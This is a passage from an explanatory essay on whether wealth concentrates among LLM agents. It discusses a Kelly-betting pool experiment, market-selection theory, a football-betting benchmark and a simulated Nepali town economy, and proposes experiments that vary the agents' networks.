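Qian tested the gap law separately by asking agents to state the probability of each outcome. The largest mismatch between the growth gap and the information gap was 0.046 nats, just under the limit of 0.05 that Qian had set in advance. But both gaps came from the same stated probabilities, and Qian acknowledges that they must match if those probabilities are exactly right. The test therefore mainly shows that the model can calculate the odds when it knows how reliable its sensor is. Even a mismatch of 0.046 would change the ratio of two agents' wealth by a factor of about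 six over 40 rounds.

### Equal information, unequal wealth

Qian also ran a pool in which two agents, the clones, always saw the same coin and a third agent saw a different one. The clones should have stayed equally rich. They did in two runs, but in two others they finished with their combined wealth split 75 to 25 and 37.5 to 62.5. The fifth run produced no result because nobody bet on the correct outcome in one round, so there was no one to pay.

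Qian's explanation is that the model's answers vary randomly and the agents bet everything on their favourite outcomes. If the clones choose differently in one round, the one that chooses wrongly is permanently eliminated.

This doesn't fit the two unequal runs well, because the poorer clone still had at least 25% of their combined wealth. A 75 to 25 split could come from a single round in which both clones bet on the correct outcome but one bet three times as large a share of its money on it. The failed run is better evidence of reckless betting. An agent that sees one of the three coins can rule out only four of the eight outcomes, so under Kelly's rule it would spread its money over the other four and always have some money on the correct one.

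When one clone gets ahead by accident, nothing in the pool corrects the lead. The clones have equal information, so the gap law predicts that their wealth will grow at the same rate, and the richer clone stays ahead until another accident. Chance could therefore concentrate wealth among equally informed agents, as it does in random trade.

### Do markets reward the best-informed?

Economists call the movement of wealth towards traders with more accurate beliefs market selection. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) shows that it works exactly like learning from evidence. When an agent thinks an event has a 60% chance and the market price implies 50%, the agent's wealth rises by 20% if the event happens (0.6/0.5 = 1.2). Bayes' rule would raise our confidence in that agent by the same factor. Each agent's share of the wealth therefore acts as a running estimate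 of the chance that its beliefs are the right ones, and the market price improves as money moves to better forecasters. An agent that becomes dominant this way may be good for anyone who relies on the price.

Blume and Easley (2006) prove in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that patience and beliefs alone determine which traders survive in complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event. In incomplete markets, traders with less accurate beliefs may survive too.

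Selection can also be slow. In an example from *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015), one trader knows that an event has a 50% chance and the other believes the chance is 55%. Over 100 periods, the mistaken trader's consumption falls only from 0.49 to 0.43 on average, although it eventually approaches zero. Measured as in the gap law, the mistake is about 0.005 nats per period, 65 times smaller than the gap between Qian's two best sensors. If the two can trade only a simple bond, the mistaken trader's consumption rises on average, because that trader is pessimistic and saves more.

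Agents in real markets also aren't told how reliable their information is. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had frontier models from early 2026 bet on a season of English Premier League football at real bookmakers' odds. Every model lost money on average. The best lost 8%, and only 3 of 25 runs made a profit. The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% made the task harder, but even without it, an agent can profit from its forecasts only if they are better than those already built into the odds.

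### A town where money hardly moves

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated 100 agents in Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal. The agents can work shifts, buy food and pay each other, and those that own businesses can set prices and wages. The simulation tracks every rupee, including what tourists bring in. Most runs used the model Qwen3.8-27B and lasted two simulated weeks, but four lasted 12 weeks and one lasted 26.

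Agents could see only what was within 80 metres of them. The town had 762 businesses, though fewer than half made any sales when tourists were scarce. Agents dealt with these businesses as workers and customers but had little direct contact with each other, since about 97% of invitations to talk failed. They failed mainly because the software limited how many conversations an agent could be in at once, so the failure rate doesn't show that the agents were unsociable.

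Most of the money from tourists stayed with the businesses. When Regmi and colleagues raised the rate of tourist arrivals twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.6 times. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each of those earned about three times as much. Total wages rose by only 3%, which could be due to chance, and owners changed only about 0.3% of menu prices.

Money given directly to agents didn't move much either. One day into some runs, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each. Thirteen days later, their lead over the other agents was still 96.7% of that amount. They had spent only about 200 rupees more than agents who got nothing, and that difference could be due to chance.

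Regmi and colleagues contrast this with people, who typically spend 20–50% of a windfall. The comparison is somewhat unfair because studies of people usually follow spending for months. The agents may also have had little to buy besides food.

### A ranking that changes slowly

After two weeks, the correlation between agents' starting and final wealth ranks was 0.964, where 1 would mean no agent changed rank. Only 21% of agents had moved to a different fifth of the ranking, whereas a random reshuffle would have moved 80%.

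| Length of run | Runs | Correlation of wealth ranks | Moved to a different fifth | Gini | Share of the richest ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.964 | 21% | 0.67 | 58% |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.832 | 45% | 0.65 | 54% |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.752 | 46% | 0.64 | 51% |

Wealth in the town was very unequal, but mainly because the agents started that way. In the longer runs, the richest agents' share of the wealth was lower, so there is no sign that any agent was becoming dominant. But the 26-week result comes from a single run.

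These figures count only the money in agents' own wallets and bank accounts. Tourists spent over a million rupees more in the busiest version of the town than in the quietest, but the agents' Gini coefficient stayed at 0.67 because the money was in business accounts. Counting each business's cash as its owner's could make the town's wealth look more concentrated.

Changing the model had a much larger effect than deleting the agents' memory. With gpt-oss-20b in place of Qwen, the Gini coefficient rose by about 6%, median wealth fell by 23%, and 62% more agents moved to a different fifth of the ranking. Economic actions, such as buying food, also failed about twice as often with gpt-oss, so some of the difference may come from mistakes in using the software rather than different economic choices.

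Deleting memory had no detectable effect on wealth or inequality. Regmi and colleagues ran only six matched pairs for each comparison, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Two weeks may also be too short for memories of good employers or cheap restaurants to make a difference.

### Stakes and turnover

Agents in Qian's pool had to bet all their money in every round. In the town, wages averaged about 2,600 rupees per agent over two weeks, and agents that got no grant spent about 1,900, while median wealth was about 24,000. An agent that doubled its wages would have gained only about a tenth of the median agent's wealth, so even a much more capable agent would have struggled to move up quickly.

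Smaller stakes would also slow losses in the betting pool. Suppose the agent with the perfect sensor is already so much richer than the others that its bets almost completely determine the payouts. After 40 rounds, an agent with the 10% sensor that bets all its money by Kelly's rule typically has less than a 400,000th of it left. If it bets only a tenth of its money each round, it still has about 48%. It would lose nothing if it could stop betting, an option that Qian's agents didn't have but most traders in real markets do.

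Turnover therefore gives a better-informed agent more chances to take money from others. *Relaxation in statistical many-agent economy models* describes a similar effect in random trade, where wealth settles in a time inversely proportional to the share of it that agents put into each trade. Wealth takes ten times as long to settle when agents save 99% as when they save 90%.

But turnover can also spread wealth. In *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy*, random gains and losses concentrate wealth and exchange between agents spreads it out, so wealth condenses when there is too little exchange. The effect of turnover depends on how agents use their money, since betting against each other moves it towards the better-informed, while rich agents' spending on goods can reach poorer agents as wages. The town had little of either kind of turnover, which protected the agents who were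 already rich and kept a new leader from emerging.

Dominance can reduce turnover. *When does inequality freeze an economy?* (2016) models agents who randomly offer each other goods at fixed prices. As wealth becomes more unequal, cash concentrates among a few agents and most of the others can't afford to buy, so fewer trades succeed. Similarly, the winner of Qian's pool can't win anything more once its rivals are broke.

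### Whose money is at risk

In the pool, every agent could win money from every other agent in every round. In the companion theory paper, *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (Qian, 2026), agents bet separately at fixed odds and don't take money from each other, so two agents with perfect sensors can both double their money each round. Earlier versions of that paper wrongly claimed that such agents' combined growth was limited by how much there was to know about the world. That limit applies if they pool their money and information and bet as one.

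However, betting separately would not make the agents' shares more equal. At even odds over 40 rounds, the agent with the 10% sensor would typically turn one unit into about 2.5 million, and the agent with the perfect sensor would turn one unit into about 1.1 trillion, which is still about 440,000 times as much. Because the shared pool is closed, the other agents pay for the winner's gains and go broke. At fixed odds, a bookmaker would pay instead and both agents would get richer, though no real bookmaker could afford this for long.

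The agents in the town were only loosely connected in this sense. They earned wages from businesses and spent money there, but one agent's success didn't automatically reduce another's wealth. Tourists brought in new money, so a business could grow without taking money from the agents.

### Splitting the pool

Neither study was designed to vary the network, but Qian's pool could easily be adapted to do so. Researchers could give 30 agents equal starting wealth and sensors of slightly different quality, then compare one pool of 30 with ten pools of three. If the gap law holds and the runs are long enough, the best-informed agent should end up with all the wealth in the single pool. In the divided market, each pool should have its own winner, and no agent should hold more than 10% of the total wealth. Adding more pools of three would lower that maximum, but a single pool would still have one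 dominant agent however many agents joined.

Splitting the pool could also change who wins. An agent with a mediocre sensor would get rich if its two rivals had worse ones, and the second-best agent of the 30 could go broke because it shared a pool with the best. Moving agents between pools would show how much of an agent's wealth came from its information and how much from its position.

Overlapping pools would be a harder test. Suppose A, the best-informed agent, shares a pool with B, and B shares another with C, the worst-informed. B could win C's money and then lose it to A, so A would profit from an agent it never meets. But if B lost to A too quickly, it would have nothing left to bet against C, and C would keep its money, an outcome resembling local condensation in random trade.

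Researchers could also add links that carry information instead of money. Qian tested a case where one agent sees an irrelevant coin flip and the other sees only whether that flip matches the coin they are betting on. Each reading is useless alone, but together they reveal how the coin landed. When Qian showed both readings to a single agent, its stated probabilities were worth 0.62 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69. Two clones with the same reading gained nothing by combining what they had seen. A link between two poorly informed agents could therefore be worth more than a link between two well-informed ones, but Qian didn't test whether separate agents would share their readings honestly.

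### Redrawing the town's contacts

Regmi and colleagues planned to vary how far agents could see, but tested changes to the model, memory and layout instead. The layout test came closest to varying the network. A second, independently generated arrangement of agents and places changed the Gini coefficient by only 0.1%. But both arrangements came from the same procedure, so they may have given agents similar numbers of contacts. The test doesn't show what would happen if a few businesses were within reach of everyone.

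A stronger test would compare a sight radius of 80 metres with one that covers the whole town, keeping starting wealth, prices and tourist numbers the same. Another version could keep the average number of contacts the same but place a few businesses where nearly every agent passes them. Regmi and colleagues have released the record of every transaction from their existing runs, so researchers could first check whether the businesses with the most distinct customers also earned the most.

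Two weeks would probably be too short to see an effect on wealth, whatever the network. Researchers would need runs of at least 12 weeks, or a town where money moves faster. To speed it up, they could, for example, charge agents rent or, as Regmi and colleagues suggest, remind owners that they can raise wages. Testing each network with money moving slowly and then quickly would show whether the town has no dominant agent because of who can reach whom or because so little money changes hands.
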